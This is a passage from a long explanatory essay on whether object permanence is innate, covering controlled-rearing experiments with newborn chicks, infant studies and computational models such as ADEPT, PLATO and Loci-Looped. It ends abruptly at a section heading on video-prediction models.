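Suppose a newborn watches a cat walk behind a sofa for the first time. If the *content* of the object principles is innate, the newborn already expects the cat to be behind the sofa. If only some *learning machinery* is innate, the newborn lacks this expectation but will acquire it quickly, perhaps because the brain readily links what appears in one place with what appears nearby a moment later. A third possibility is that only a bias in *attention* is innate. A newborn drawn to moving edges will watch many cats disappear and reappear, and an ordinary ability to learn could then be enough for it to acquire the expectation.

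*Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) reviews examples of biases in other animals. Chicks that have never seen a face approach face-like patterns, which is a bias in attention. Rats associate a taste with sickness more easily than with an electric shock, which is a bias in how they learn.

Raising an animal in an abnormal world can help separate these possibilities. An innate expectation should appear the first time something goes out of sight, whereas one the animal learns, with or without special help, should depend on what the animal has experienced. With such tests in mind, Spelke calls a cognitive system innate if it already works on an infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to, and learned if those encounters shape it. By this definition, a system could mature months after birth and still be innate.

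### Chicks in two strange worlds

Nobody can ethically raise a human baby in a virtual world, and newborn babies can do little to show what they expect. Domestic chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally the hen, and trying to stay near it. If that object goes out of sight, the chick has a reason to look for it.

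In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched 16 chicks in darkness, wore night-vision goggles to carry them to separate chambers, and controlled nearly everything the chicks saw. Two walls of each chamber were monitors. The food troughs were transparent, and the food was grain because a heap of grain doesn't behave like an object.

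For their first four days, eight of the chicks saw a red, three-lobed object move around an otherwise empty virtual room, where nothing ever passed in front of it. They imprinted on the object even though it was only an image. In later tests, a chick started each trial by walking up to the object. Two screens then rose from the virtual floor. Either the object moved behind a screen, or a screen slid over to the object, covered it and returned to its place with the object still behind it. A camera then recorded for two minutes which screen the chick stayed near.

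The other eight chicks spent their first four days watching the object go behind one of two screens, thousands of times. After a delay of up to 20 seconds, the screens sank into the floor. Four chicks always saw the object where it had gone, while the other four always saw it behind the opposite screen, which it could not have reached by any continuous path. The object's location was perfectly predictable for both groups. During the tests, the screens stayed up, so the chicks got no further information about where hidden objects go.

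The table shows how strongly the chicks favoured the screen where an object that obeyed continuity would be. The effect size is their average preference divided by its standard deviation across chicks, so it measures how consistent the chicks were, not how many seconds they spent at the screen.

| World the chicks grew up in | Test | Effect size, two minutes | Effect size, first minute | Chicks with a reliable preference in the first minute |
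|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever hidden | Object goes behind a screen | 2.31 | 2.93 | 8 of 8 |
| Nothing ever hidden | Screen collects the object | 1.45 | 1.37 | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden object stays put | Object goes behind a screen | 2.29 | 5.59 | 4 of 4 |
| Hidden object teleports | Object goes behind a screen | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4 of 4 |

The chicks from the teleporting world went to the screen where they had last seen the object, although it had never been there when the screens came down. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence.

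The chicks completed an average of well over a thousand trials each, so there is little doubt about what these 16 chicks did. The comparison between the two groups of four is much weaker. Wood and colleagues describe their behaviour as nearly identical, but with so few animals, even a fairly large effect of the teleporting could go unnoticed. The chicks from the teleporting world also took only the easiest test, which a chick could pass by staying near the place where it last saw its companion, whether or not it represents the companion as still existing. That strategy works less well when a screen collects the object, but only the chicks that had never seen anything hidden took that test. Going to the wrong screen while growing up also had little consequence for a chick, because the screens came down within about 25 seconds.

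Some kinds of experience affect whether object permanence develops. Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, raised chicks with objects that visibly jumped from place to place, and these chicks did not develop object permanence. Chicks that saw objects move smoothly but never saw them hidden developed it within days. The 2024 paper describes the effect of visible jumps more mildly, as an impairment.

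Chicks therefore seem to need to see things move continuously in the open, but not to see them reappear from behind anything. Perhaps their brains learn from what changes between one moment and the next, and ignore where an object turns up after a gap. A jumping object may also be hard to follow or become attached to, in which case the chicks may have searched badly for reasons that had little to do with object permanence.

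### Waves in the retina or a reflex in the midbrain

Wood and colleagues suggest how a chick could come to expect continuous motion before seeing anything. Well before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Each wave is a bounded patch that holds together and moves along a connected path, much as an object does. Brain cells strengthen their connections according to the timing of their signals, which favours links between events close together in time. In simulations, networks that combine these waves with this kind of learning rule develop useful visual priors on their own. A critical period, after which connections hardly change, might then preserve those priors.

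Wood and colleagues present the critical period as speculation, and the simulations don't show that retinal waves produce object permanence in chicks. Altering the waves before hatching and then testing the chicks would be a more direct test. If the proposal is right, the brain learns the expectation from its own activity. The expectation would still be innate by Spelke's definition, because the chick acquires it without encountering any objects.

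In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the results but doubts that learning is needed to explain them. He points to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure (called the optic tectum in birds) that turns the eyes and head towards sudden sights and sounds. It might keep a map of the visual field, estimating how likely each point is to contain something worth approaching. New sights would update the estimates, and when part of the scene moved, its estimates would move with it.

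Suppose the object goes behind the left screen. The chick goes left because it estimates that the object is probably there and sees nothing to lower that estimate. If the screens then drop and reveal the object on the right, the chick updates its estimates but still calculates them the same way. Even after 5,000 such surprises, it would go left whenever the object went behind the left screen. If a screen picked up the object and moved, estimates that change with the scene would also follow that screen.

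Byrnes calls this a hunch and could not confirm that the map shifts when the eyes move. Rats without a cortex can still swim to a platform they can see, which gives the idea some indirect support. The effect of visible jumps is hard to reconcile with the idea, since a fixed procedure shouldn't need practice with smooth motion, though Byrnes allows for some adjustable settings. If Byrnes is right, evolution put the continuity principle into a routine for steering the body, and the chick's learned world-model might contain something else. Measuring where a chick stands cannot rule out that it learned the object would reappear on the right while its midbrain steered it left.

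### Expecting an empty place

An object index cannot represent that a place is empty, because there is nothing for it to attach to. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, Szabó and colleagues (2022) tested whether eight-day-old chicks can represent that a place is empty. The chicks, which had imprinted on a red cylinder, watched it go behind a screen or leave the arena, and then the screen fell.

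27 chicks looked for 15.4 seconds when the cylinder was unexpectedly missing and 12.7 seconds when they should have expected an empty place. Another 28 chicks looked for 12.9 seconds when the cylinder was unexpectedly present and 14.6 seconds when they should have expected it to be there. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

Szabó and colleagues also recorded which eye the chicks used, since birds with eyes on the sides of their heads tend to inspect new things with the left eye. They scored eye use from −1 (right eye only) to 1 (left eye only). Two more experiments, with 31 and 22 chicks, tested other explanations for a left-eye bias. In one, the screen stood upright from the start, so the chicks could not compare the result with a memory of bare floor. In the other, the object that unexpectedly appeared differed from the one that had left. Across the three experiments on absence,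 the average score was 0.12 when an object appeared unexpectedly and −0.05 when it appeared as expected. The difference came from the females, which scored 0.18 and −0.16, while males scored 0.07 and 0.03.

This evidence is tentative. Szabó and colleagues had predicted a left-eye bias for every kind of unexpected event, but found it only when an object appeared, and reliably only in one sex. The chicks had also watched the cylinder go behind the screen and come back during a warm-up, so they had already seen it hidden. If the result holds up, chicks represent more than object indexes allow. A map like the one Byrnes describes could explain part of the result, because a low estimate at a place amounts to expecting nothing there.

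### Newborn babies and the hidden rod

Four-month-olds who watch a rod move behind a block treat it as one connected rod. Newborns in early versions of the experiment treated it as separate pieces. Perhaps they hadn't noticed that the rod was behind the block, so Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, made the display easier. They put the rod 15 cm behind the block, reduced the block's height from 4.4 cm to 2.4 cm, and added a dotted background for the rod to cover and uncover as it moved.

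Slater and colleagues tested 16 newborns, who were 42 hours old on average. After habituation, 13 of them looked more at a complete rod than at two separate pieces, and the complete rod got 66.2% of the looking time. This suggests that they had seen only pieces during habituation. The researchers thought that the block hiding part of the rod might still have been too big, that an innate ability might emerge as sensitivity to shared motion matures during the first month, or that babies might need experience of objects.

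The idea about motion has since gained support. *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants* (Valenza, Leo and Simion, 2006) used stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears at a series of separate positions instead of moving smoothly. With this motion, newborns averaging 72 hours old saw the rod as connected. *Early development of object unity* (Valenza and Bulf, 2011) reported the same result with a real block, and with four fragments arranged to create the illusion of a rectangle in front of the rod. Rotating the fragments removed the illusion, and newborns no longer seemed to see a connected rod.

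These successes make the earlier failures poor evidence that newborns lack the ability. They don't show that the ability is independent of experience, since the newborns had been seeing for three days, but three days leaves much less time for learning than two months does.

Two-month-olds show no preference after the ordinary display. With a narrower block, or one with gaps in it, they look longer at the broken rod, as four-month-olds do. Johnson (2004), in *Development of Perceptual Completion in Infancy*, tested two-month-olds to see whether infants complete the rod as soon as they can detect its motion. They completed it only when the visible ends lined up across a narrow block, even though they could distinguish the patterns of motion in all the displays. Detecting motion was therefore not enough. Johnson also found that four-month-olds needed the ends to line up, which conflicts with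 the earlier result for a rod joined to a mismatched polygon. Young infants probably combine several cues, and Spelke's principles rely too exclusively on motion. But infants could do this without having learned to.

### Two minutes of practice

More direct evidence of learning comes from infants' eye movements. Johnson and colleagues showed four-month-olds a ball moving back and forth behind a box in eight 30-second trials. The infants looked ahead to where the ball would reappear no more often than when it reappeared on a random side, and they got worse over time. Other four-month-olds first watched the ball without the box for four trials. They then anticipated its return more often, even if the ball had moved vertically in practice and horizontally in the test. Six-month-olds anticipated the ball well without any practice.

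The improvement vanished after a 30-second break, but a single reminder trial restored it. One practice trial on its own had no effect. Practice probably made the ball easier to follow and let infants use an expectation they already had, since it seems unlikely that they would learn in two minutes that objects persist and forget it 30 seconds later. But the reminder's effect shows that practice left some trace, and everyday life provides reminders all day. As with the chicks, seeing smooth motion in the open helped, but watching the ball repeatedly disappear and return did not.

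Attention also plays a part. Three-month-olds who looked back and forth between the ends of the rod were more likely to see a single rod, and they were also better at finding an odd item among many. In another study, infants between four and a half and seven and a half months watched a wedge turn through an angle too small to reveal its back. Those who had more experience sitting up, and who handled toys while looking at them, were more likely to expect the wedge to be solid. Merely grasping and holding things did not predict this.

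These are correlations, and more mature infants might do better at everything, though the grasping result makes that less likely. Together, Johnson's findings make a good case that infants learn to bridge wide gaps and fill in the backs of things, but the case that they learn to expect hidden objects to persist at all is much weaker.

### What naming evolution leaves unexplained

Supporters of innate content also argue that infants lack the evidence to learn that objects persist. Nobody sees an object stop existing behind a sofa, so an infant cannot compare cases where objects persist with cases where they don't. But a learner may not need that comparison, since it could predict where a cat that went behind the sofa will reappear and improve its predictions with each success or mistake.

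Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object to settling the question by calling core knowledge a product of evolution. Natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population, but every chick or baby still has to develop its abilities anew from genes, cells and surroundings. Finding an ability at birth doesn't reveal how it developed, and finding it in an animal raised without some experience shows only that the ability can develop without that experience. They also distrust comparisons between species, since a bird's wing and a human arm share an ancestor but differ in important ways. Even birds seem to differ in how they perceive partly hidden objects. Newly hatched chicks that have imprinted on a partly covered triangle prefer a complete triangle to fragments, whereas adult pigeons apparently respond only to the visible surfaces.

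Spelke replies that Moore and Lewkowicz define learning too broadly, as any change in function that results from experience. By that definition, a concussion that changes how someone thinks would count as learning. They also want researchers to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out, but no experiment on a living animal could rule out every kind. On learning in the womb, she notes that rats and chicks reared in the dark see at least as well as newborn babies. She suspects that the experiences that matter most before birth come from inside the brain. Spelke (1998) had already urged critics of nativism to join in research on the origins of knowledge.

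Moore and Lewkowicz are right that an appeal to evolution supplies no developmental mechanism. Spelke is also right that researchers can find out, without knowing the mechanism, whether an animal needs to see hidden objects return, and the chick study answers that question for chicks. Retinal waves are the kind of mechanism Moore and Lewkowicz ask for, and Spelke is one of the five researchers who proposed them as an explanation for the chicks' behaviour.

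Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think that Spelke allows too little innate structure. They ask what belongs to the *acquisition base*, all the unlearned psychological structures that make other learning possible. Besides core systems, it might contain attentional biases, rules of thumb for particular subjects, motivations, and ways of representing events, individuals and kinds. Some of these structures might not be present at birth.

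Spelke worries that extra innate concepts would make learning harder, because a learner would have too many combinations to consider. Six concepts make 15 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Margolis and Laurence answer that a learner with nothing but colours and edges could also combine them endlessly without reaching a useful idea. Adults have thousands of concepts and still learn. Some ideas may also be impossible to learn without innate concepts to build on. For example, a learner with no notion that things could be otherwise would have trouble framing the idea of possibility.

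Spelke partly concedes this last point. When rats meet an unexpected barrier, brain cells that represent places fire in sequences that trace alternative routes, and similar sequences occur in animals that have never taken any action. She therefore accepts that some representation of possibility may be innate, but thinks it builds on core knowledge of places. Margolis and Laurence help explain how innate attention and innate content could work together, but their list is so open-ended that almost any finding could be added to it. Each item therefore needs its own evidence.

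### The price of a rigid expectation

A few dozen events in the teleporting world could overturn even a strong prior. Suppose a chick starts out a million times more confident that hidden objects stay put than that they switch screens, and each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.95 to the outcome it predicts and 0.05 to the other. Every switch then multiplies the odds in favour of switching by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. After four switches, the odds still favour staying put by nearly 8 to 1, but after five they favour switching by about 2.5 to 1. Even if each event favoured switching by only 3 to 2, 35 events would be enough to reverse the initial odds.

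Thousands of switches should therefore have overturned any ordinary prior. If the chicks' behaviour reflected their expectations, either they could not consider the possibility of switching, or they did not treat events behind the screens as evidence. They might have taken the object on the right for a second, identical one, but when the screens fell they could also see that the place on the left was empty.

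Such rigidity does almost no harm in a farmyard, where hens don't jump instantly from one place to another. A chick that had to learn this from experience might lose its mother the first time she walked behind a bush, but chicks that had never seen anything hidden could find their companion without training. Wood and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a similar start, with a "prenatal" phase of training on wave-like data and a critical period that fixes what they learn in place. Such a system might need far fewer examples of things going out of sight. The chicks' only companions, however, were images on a monitor, for which the expectation was false, and the system could be as hard to correct as the chicks were in such cases.

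## Computational models with objects built in

A programmer can write expectations about objects directly into a model, rather than having a network acquire them in training, the approach Wood and colleagues suggest. Several groups have done so, and their programs show how a world-model with objects as its units can work and how much people have to supply to make it work.

### From a picture to a list of objects

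A typical model of this kind first turns a picture into a list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a rough shape. It might list a ball as round, 6 cm across, 40 cm from the left wall and moving right at 10 cm per second. A *dynamics rule* then updates the list, so that one second later the ball is at 50 cm. The model compares the updated list with the next picture, either by drawing the picture that the list implies (rendering) or by finding the objects in the new picture and matching them with the entries. It uses any mismatch to correct the list.

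When the ball rolls behind a screen, its entry stays on the list. The dynamics rule keeps updating the ball's position, and the comparison accounts for the screen hiding it. Object permanence is therefore built into the format, because deleting an entry takes a special step. The entry also works like an object index, since it remains the same entry even if the ball's colour changes.

This design grew out of a theory about adults. As Xu and Cai recount, Peter Battaglia and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people predict physical events by running an approximate simulation, like the physics engine in a computer game. The simulation is probabilistic and runs many times with small random differences. If the ball comes out from behind the screen in 95 of 100 runs, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.95.

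### Surprise as a number

In these models, *surprise* measures how improbable an observation was under the model's predictions. It is usually defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observation, −ln p. An event with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, the total surprise of a sequence is the sum of the surprises of its observations.

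Suppose a ball rolling at 10 cm per second goes behind a screen 30 cm wide. It should come out after three seconds. The model assigns a probability of 0.989 to the ball rolling on, 0.01 to it stopping behind the screen, and 0.001 to it ceasing to exist. After five seconds, the model checks whether the ball has come out. If it hasn't, somebody lowers the screen.

| Observation | Probability | Surprise |
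|---|---|---|
| The ball is in view after five seconds | 0.989 | 0.01 |
| No ball is in view after five seconds | 0.011 | 4.51 |
| The screen then drops and the ball is there | 0.909 | 0.10 |
| The screen then drops and nothing is there | 0.091 | 2.40 |

The last two probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Once the ball has failed to appear, it must have either stopped or ceased to exist, and stopping was ten times as likely at the start. The model therefore gives a high probability to the ball being behind the screen, so an empty floor there produces a second surprise. The two surprises add up to 6.91, which is −ln 0.001, the surprise of a ball ceasing to exist.

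If the programmer had set that last probability to zero, the empty floor would have been infinitely surprising, and the model would have had no possibilities left to continue from. A usable model has to give violations of its principles an extremely low but nonzero probability.

### ADEPT

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presents a model along these lines called ADEPT, for "Approximate Derenderer, Extended Physics, and Tracking". Spelke was one of the seven researchers.

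ADEPT's perception module starts with a network that outlines each object in a frame. A second network takes the outlined region, the current frame and two earlier frames, and estimates the object's type, size, location, velocity and rotation. The only types are large, thin slabs, which serve as screens, and ellipsoids (stretched or flattened balls), which represent everything else. ADEPT therefore represents a toy rabbit and a bowling pin in much the same way. Smith and colleagues chose such coarse shapes partly so that the model could handle unfamiliar objects, and partly because young infants often ignore an object's kind when they track it.

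The reasoning module keeps many complete guesses about the scene, called particles, each with its own list of objects. At every frame, a physics engine moves the objects in each guess, with small random differences between guesses. ADEPT then weights the guesses by how well their silhouettes overlap with those in the picture. If two silhouettes of 100 pixels each share 80, they cover 120 pixels in total, so the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. ADEPT copies good guesses and drops poor ones. In the example of the ball, 1,000 guesses might include 989 in which it rolls on, 10 in which it stops and one in which it no longer exists. If no ball appears, ADEPT drops the 989 and replaces them with copies of the other 11.

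An ordinary physics engine would never produce the guess without a ball. Smith and colleagues therefore gave every object a very small chance of appearing, disappearing or changing velocity for no reason. They also used the current picture to guide these rare changes, so the model doesn't need millions of guesses to include the right one. ADEPT's score for a whole video is the highest surprise at any moment in it, which would be 4.51 for the ball that vanished.

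Only the perception module learned from the training set, which had 1,000 computer-generated videos of objects moving without colliding. The test used 1,512 videos with objects absent from the training set, in eight scenarios that mostly copied infant studies. Smith and colleagues paired videos of impossible events with similar videos of possible ones and scored each model by how often it gave the impossible event the higher surprise. Guessing would score 0.5. They also tested three neural networks that had no list of objects. The table shows ADEPT's score beside the best network's score in each scenario.

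| Impossible event | ADEPT | Best network without objects |
|---|---|---|
| An object appears from nowhere behind a screen | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| An object vanishes behind a screen | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| A screen rotates through an object, then back to reveal it | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| The same, but the video ends after the first rotation | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| One object skips the gap between two screens | 0.79 | 0.77 |
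| An object crosses the gap, yet two turn up at the end | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| An object passes behind a screen too quickly | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| An object gets past a solid wall | 0.68 | 0.52 |

ADEPT averaged 0.79 and the best single network 0.63. Only ADEPT beat chance in every scenario. Its advantage was large when something vanished or appeared out of sight. With the rotating screen, though, a network with no objects built in separated the possible and impossible rotations at least as well as ADEPT did, so longer looking at the full rotation is weak evidence that an infant has an object list.

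Sixty adults rated how surprising they found 64 of the videos. ADEPT came close to their performance in six scenarios and fell well short in the other two, the object from nowhere and the solid wall. In one of its mistakes with the wall, an object that should have stopped on the left turned up just to the right of the wall. The perception module located the object correctly, but the reasoning module kept it on the left. It compared the two positions by distance, ignoring the wall between them, and so treated the small mismatch as measurement error.

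ADEPT's programmers supplied most of what makes it resemble an infant, including the physics engine, the format of the list, the two shapes and the rare exceptions. Smith and colleagues say that they take object representations as given and leave the model to learn how to get from pictures to objects. ADEPT's success shows that the built-in expectations are enough to produce the right pattern of surprise, but it offers no evidence about where infants get them.

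### PLATO

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, kept the objects but removed the physics engine. Their model, PLATO (Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects), had to learn how objects move.

PLATO receives each frame and a set of *segmentation masks*, which mark the pixels belonging to each object. Its perception module compresses the visible part of each object into a code of 16 numbers, from which it can redraw that part. Some of the numbers came to track properties such as position, height and width, although nobody assigned them meanings. The model has eight slots for these codes and leaves unused slots empty. A dynamics network with a separate memory for each slot then predicts every object's next code from its earlier codes and the influence of the other objects.

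The training videos, 300,000 clips of two seconds each, showed objects rolling, colliding, falling into containers and going out of sight behind a curtain. The tests covered five concepts:

- **Continuity:** a ball passes behind two pillars and should appear in the gap.
- **Object persistence:** a plank falls on a block and should come to rest propped up.
- **Solidity:** a block dropped into a container should not go through the bottom.
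- **Unchangeableness:** a row of objects behind a curtain should look the same when the curtain rises.
- **Directional inertia:** a ball that hits a heavy block at an angle should bounce off at the matching angle.

Piloto and colleagues designed their videos so that no single frame shows whether an event is possible. In one possible video, a plank falls on a block and stays propped up. In another, it falls flat on an empty floor. At one point in the fall, the plank hides the place where the block might be, and the two videos share an identical frame. Swapping the endings at that frame makes two impossible videos, one where a block seems to vanish and one where a block seems to come from nowhere. The possible and impossible pairs contain exactly the same frames, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a model can tell them apart only if it retains information from earlier in the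 video.

PLATO makes a single prediction without a probability, so its surprise is the squared difference between the predicted and observed pixels, summed over the video. If a model assigns its errors a bell-curve distribution of fixed width, the logarithmic measure, −ln p, is the squared error times one constant, plus a second constant, so the two measures rank videos of equal length in the same order.

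The comparison models used one code for the whole scene instead of one for each object. The table shows the larger model, whose code had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight slots combined. This model's dynamics network had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's. Each figure is the proportion of 5,000 test sets in which the impossible videos had the higher total surprise, averaged over five training runs.

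| Concept | PLATO | Model without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Directional inertia | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Solidity | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Object persistence | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Unchangeableness | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The model without objects did no better than chance on three concepts. Its results for directional inertia varied so much between runs that they were not reliably above chance either.

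PLATO's margins were often small. Impossible videos produced about 9% more error than possible ones for continuity, and only about 1.4% more for unchangeableness. The extra error in these totals could also come from another part of the scene, so Xu and Cai measure a model's error only where and when the evidence of a violation appears. But Piloto and colleagues' matched frames remove many irrelevant differences, and PLATO's error did rise at about the moments when the events became impossible.

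PLATO's best-known result is that about 28 hours of video, or 50,000 videos, were enough to train its dynamics network. With that training, PLATO averaged 0.75 over the five concepts, no worse than with all 300,000 videos. But its perception module had already trained on frames from the full set, about a week of video. With an untrained dynamics network, PLATO showed no effect, so the masks alone didn't produce the expectations.

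PLATO still got a lot of help from its masks, which came from the program that generated the videos and listed the objects in the same order in every frame. A ball that went behind a pillar therefore had the same slot when it came out. PLATO never had to infer that it was the same ball, whereas four-month-olds had to make that kind of inference when a cylinder seemed to skip the gap between two screens. PLATO also received the position of the camera. The models without objects had neither masks nor tracking, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of separate object codes and correct information about which pixels belong together. Piloto and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that received masks but did not process objects separately failed similar tests.

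They also tested PLATO, without retraining, on three of ADEPT's scenarios. On the two with a rotating screen, PLATO scored 0.97 and 0.79, against ADEPT's 0.73 and 0.79. On the one with a wall, it scored 0.77, against ADEPT's 0.68. ADEPT sometimes got wrong how far the screen had turned, whereas PLATO started from correct outlines, so the higher scores don't mean PLATO's physics is better.

Piloto and colleagues suspect that a separate code for each object helps a network by making it less likely to memorise whole scenes. In preliminary work, when the training videos closely resembled the tests, the model without object codes did nearly as well as the one with them. The object-based model's advantage grew when the test events were less familiar.

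### Finding the objects without masks

In *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) argue that PLATO avoided the problem of learning object permanence by using masks. Their own model, Loci-Looped, also has a fixed set of slots, but it has to learn which pixels belong in each, with only a picture of the empty background as extra help.

For each slot, Loci-Looped has an estimate based on the current frame and a prediction based on the past, and it learns how much weight to give each. If the frame puts a ball at pixel 40, the prediction puts it at pixel 44 and the frame gets a weight of 0.25, the slot records 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 44 = 43. When the ball is out of sight, the weight of the frame can fall to zero, so the slot uses only the prediction. Training also penalises the model for using the frame, so it learns to predict objects even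 when they are visible, which prepares it for when they are hidden.

Traub and colleagues trained Loci-Looped on ADEPT's 1,000 videos and tested it on 35 in which objects passed behind a large screen. Of the slots that had picked up an object beforehand, 96.6% still had its position nearly right when it left the scene. Without the route that carries predictions forward inside the model, the figure was 7.4%. When one of two objects failed to reappear, the model's error rose slightly when the object was due and more clearly when the screen fell. In between, the model tended to represent the missing object as stationary behind the screen, although no object in its training videos had stayed there for good. As in the ball example above, stopping was the most likely explanation left.

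A model can learn object permanence from video without anyone outlining the objects. Its designers still decided to give it slots, each holding one object with a position and an appearance.

### Rigidity and persistence from ten frames

Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, tried to model infants' object perception without a special system for objects. Their model uses *program induction*, which means it searches for a short program that explains its input. Researchers had already used versions of this method to learn concepts and grammar.

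A network first reduces each frame to a grid of codes drawn from a small set. For each code, the model makes a grid that marks where that code occurs. It then builds programs out of simple operations, which can shift the marked cells sideways or up and down, combine two grids, keep only the cells they share, or do arithmetic. The model uses Bayes' rule to score each program, balancing how well it predicts the frames against how complicated it is.

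An invented example shows how this favours rigid objects. Suppose each symbol in a program divides its prior probability by ten, and a block moves one cell to the right in each frame. The program "shift sideways, 1" has two symbols, so its prior is 1 in 100. A program that shifts the block's left and right halves separately and combines the results needs five symbols, so its prior is 1 in 100,000. Both programs predict every frame perfectly, so a single rigid block remains 1,000 times as probable as two halves that happen to move together.

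Fränken and colleagues tested the model on eight miniature worlds, each shown in ten frames. It usually found good programs after evaluating about 1,000 candidates. It treated two blocks as one object when a single rule covered both, and as two objects when one moved while the other stood still, which required two rules. It could also learn that a block was melting, so it did not require objects to be rigid.

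When a block passed behind another object, the model could fill in the missing cells where its program predicted they would be. The program "shift sideways" explains the sequence best if the block keeps moving while hidden. When the block never came out, the model converged on a program less easily.

Chicks that had only seen objects move in the open could have learned a rule of motion this way, because the simplest version of the rule would also apply behind a screen. But such a learner should also learn the rule of a world where objects teleport, and the chicks raised in one did not search according to that rule.

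The model's general-purpose tools also favor the object principles. One of its basic operations moves a whole shape without changing it, so programs for rigid motion are among the shortest it can write. Its ability to fill in unseen cells already allows for things that exist out of sight. Fränken and colleagues didn't write the object principles into the model, but they gave it a language that can express them briefly. They also trained the network that produces the codes separately, before the search for programs began, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

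### How rough is an object?

*Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) later tested the assumption that a rough shape is enough for predicting motion, using experiments that Yichen Li and colleagues had run with adults. In one experiment, 178 people watched a polygon move towards another that had disappeared from view, and pressed a key when they thought the two had met. When the true collision time was the same, they pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier if the moving polygon was heading for a notch than if it was heading for a bulge. In another experiment, 50 people often failed to notice a small triangle added inside a notch. People apparently predict collisions using a rough version of an object's shape, with its notches partly filled in.

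Gizdov and colleagues trained 16 versions of standard networks to outline polygons, then slid the outlines together at the true speeds and recorded when they touched. Early in training, the networks filled in the notches more than people do, and by the end they filled them in less. Every version matched people at some point in between, and larger networks did so sooner. After that point, the predictions became less like people's as the outlines became more accurate.

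A simple geometric operation, which closes narrow notches by swelling a shape and then shrinking it back, fitted the human average just as well. Its error was 1.6 milliseconds after the researchers tuned one setting to the human data, whereas filling every notch completely overshot by about 413 milliseconds. The networks weren't trained on human data, so they show how such shapes could arise, but not that people acquire them in the same way. The networks also received the true speeds and handled only flat polygons.

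These results support ADEPT's general approach but not its particular shapes. An ellipsoid has no notches, so it is probably too crude to match adults. The results also distinguish an object's body from its image, because the body that people use to predict a collision includes space in the notch that they can see is empty.

### Places in the scene and places in the picture

If a camera slides to the left while a ball lies still, the ball's position in the picture changes, but its position in the room stays the same. A model's variable could represent either position.

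ADEPT's variables represent places in a three-dimensional scene. Its programmers decided in advance which numbers would stand for location and velocity, and the physics engine treats them that way. Anyone who wants to find the ball in ADEPT's world-model can look it up, which is one reason such structure appeals to people who want to specify an AI's goals.

Fränken and colleagues' programs move marked cells around a grid, so their objects are regions of the picture. Loci-Looped also records positions in pixels. It distinguishes an object's whole shape from the part in view, but the shape is still a patch in the image. A model whose only objects are image patches can therefore pass a test of object permanence if it represents one patch as continuing behind another. The patch model of the camera room could be improved in the same way and still have no animals in its ontology.

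PLATO falls somewhere in between. Its codes describe only the visible part of each object, so the code for a completely hidden ball describes an empty picture. Any information PLATO keeps about the ball has to be in its memory. Some of the codes tracked position on the ground, and PLATO can separate an object's motion from the camera's because it receives the camera's position as input. The infants in the moving chair, who perceived the rod as connected only when the rod itself moved, had to work out their own motion.

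Even when a model has a variable for an object's place in the scene, the variable still gets its value from pictures. If ADEPT were shown a recording of a rolling ball, it would add a ball to its list and give it a position in the room. It cannot represent a moving picture as a picture, so its hypotheses would not include the possibility that there is no ball in the room.

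## Computational models that learn about objects from video

ADEPT's programmers gave it a format for listing objects, and PLATO received correct outlines of them. Most video models get neither. They are general-purpose networks that learn by predicting some parts of ordinary footage from others. If such a network learns to predict that hidden objects persist, then watching can be enough to learn this, at least for a machine.

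Good results could support any of three claims. The first is that the network predicts video accurately. The second is that it has a separate variable for each object, so that part of its internal state represents the cup but not the table and can change independently. The third is that this variable refers to the cup itself rather than to a cup-shaped region of the picture. The patch model of the camera room shows why each claim needs its own evidence, because it predicts every frame and has a variable for each patch but none for an animal.

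### Prediction in feature space

A network that predicts the pixels in a video of a windy street has to predict the position of every leaf, although nobody could do this half a second ahead. V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), a family of models from Meta, instead predicts *features*, the numbers a network uses to summarise part of a video. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this lets the model focus on the cars and ignore the leaves.

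During training, a network called the encoder receives a video with large blocks removed and converts what remains into features. A second network, the predictor, uses these to estimate the features of the missing blocks. A copy of the encoder processes the complete video to produce the target features, and training reduces the difference between the estimates and these targets. The encoder could make the task trivial by giving every video the same features. To discourage this, the copy's settings are a running average of the encoder's, so they change slowly. Unpredictable features add to the error, so the encoder tends to drop them, but training does not explicitly require it to keep information about objects.

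To measure surprise, researchers show the model some frames, have it predict the features of the next ones, and compare its predictions with the features the encoder produces from the actual frames. Suppose one feature is high when a ball is at the right edge of a screen, and the model predicts 0.9 for it. If the ball comes out and the feature is 0.8, the error is 0.1. If no ball comes out and the feature is 0.1, the error is 0.8. But a change in lighting could also shift the features and raise the error.

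### High scores in simple scenes

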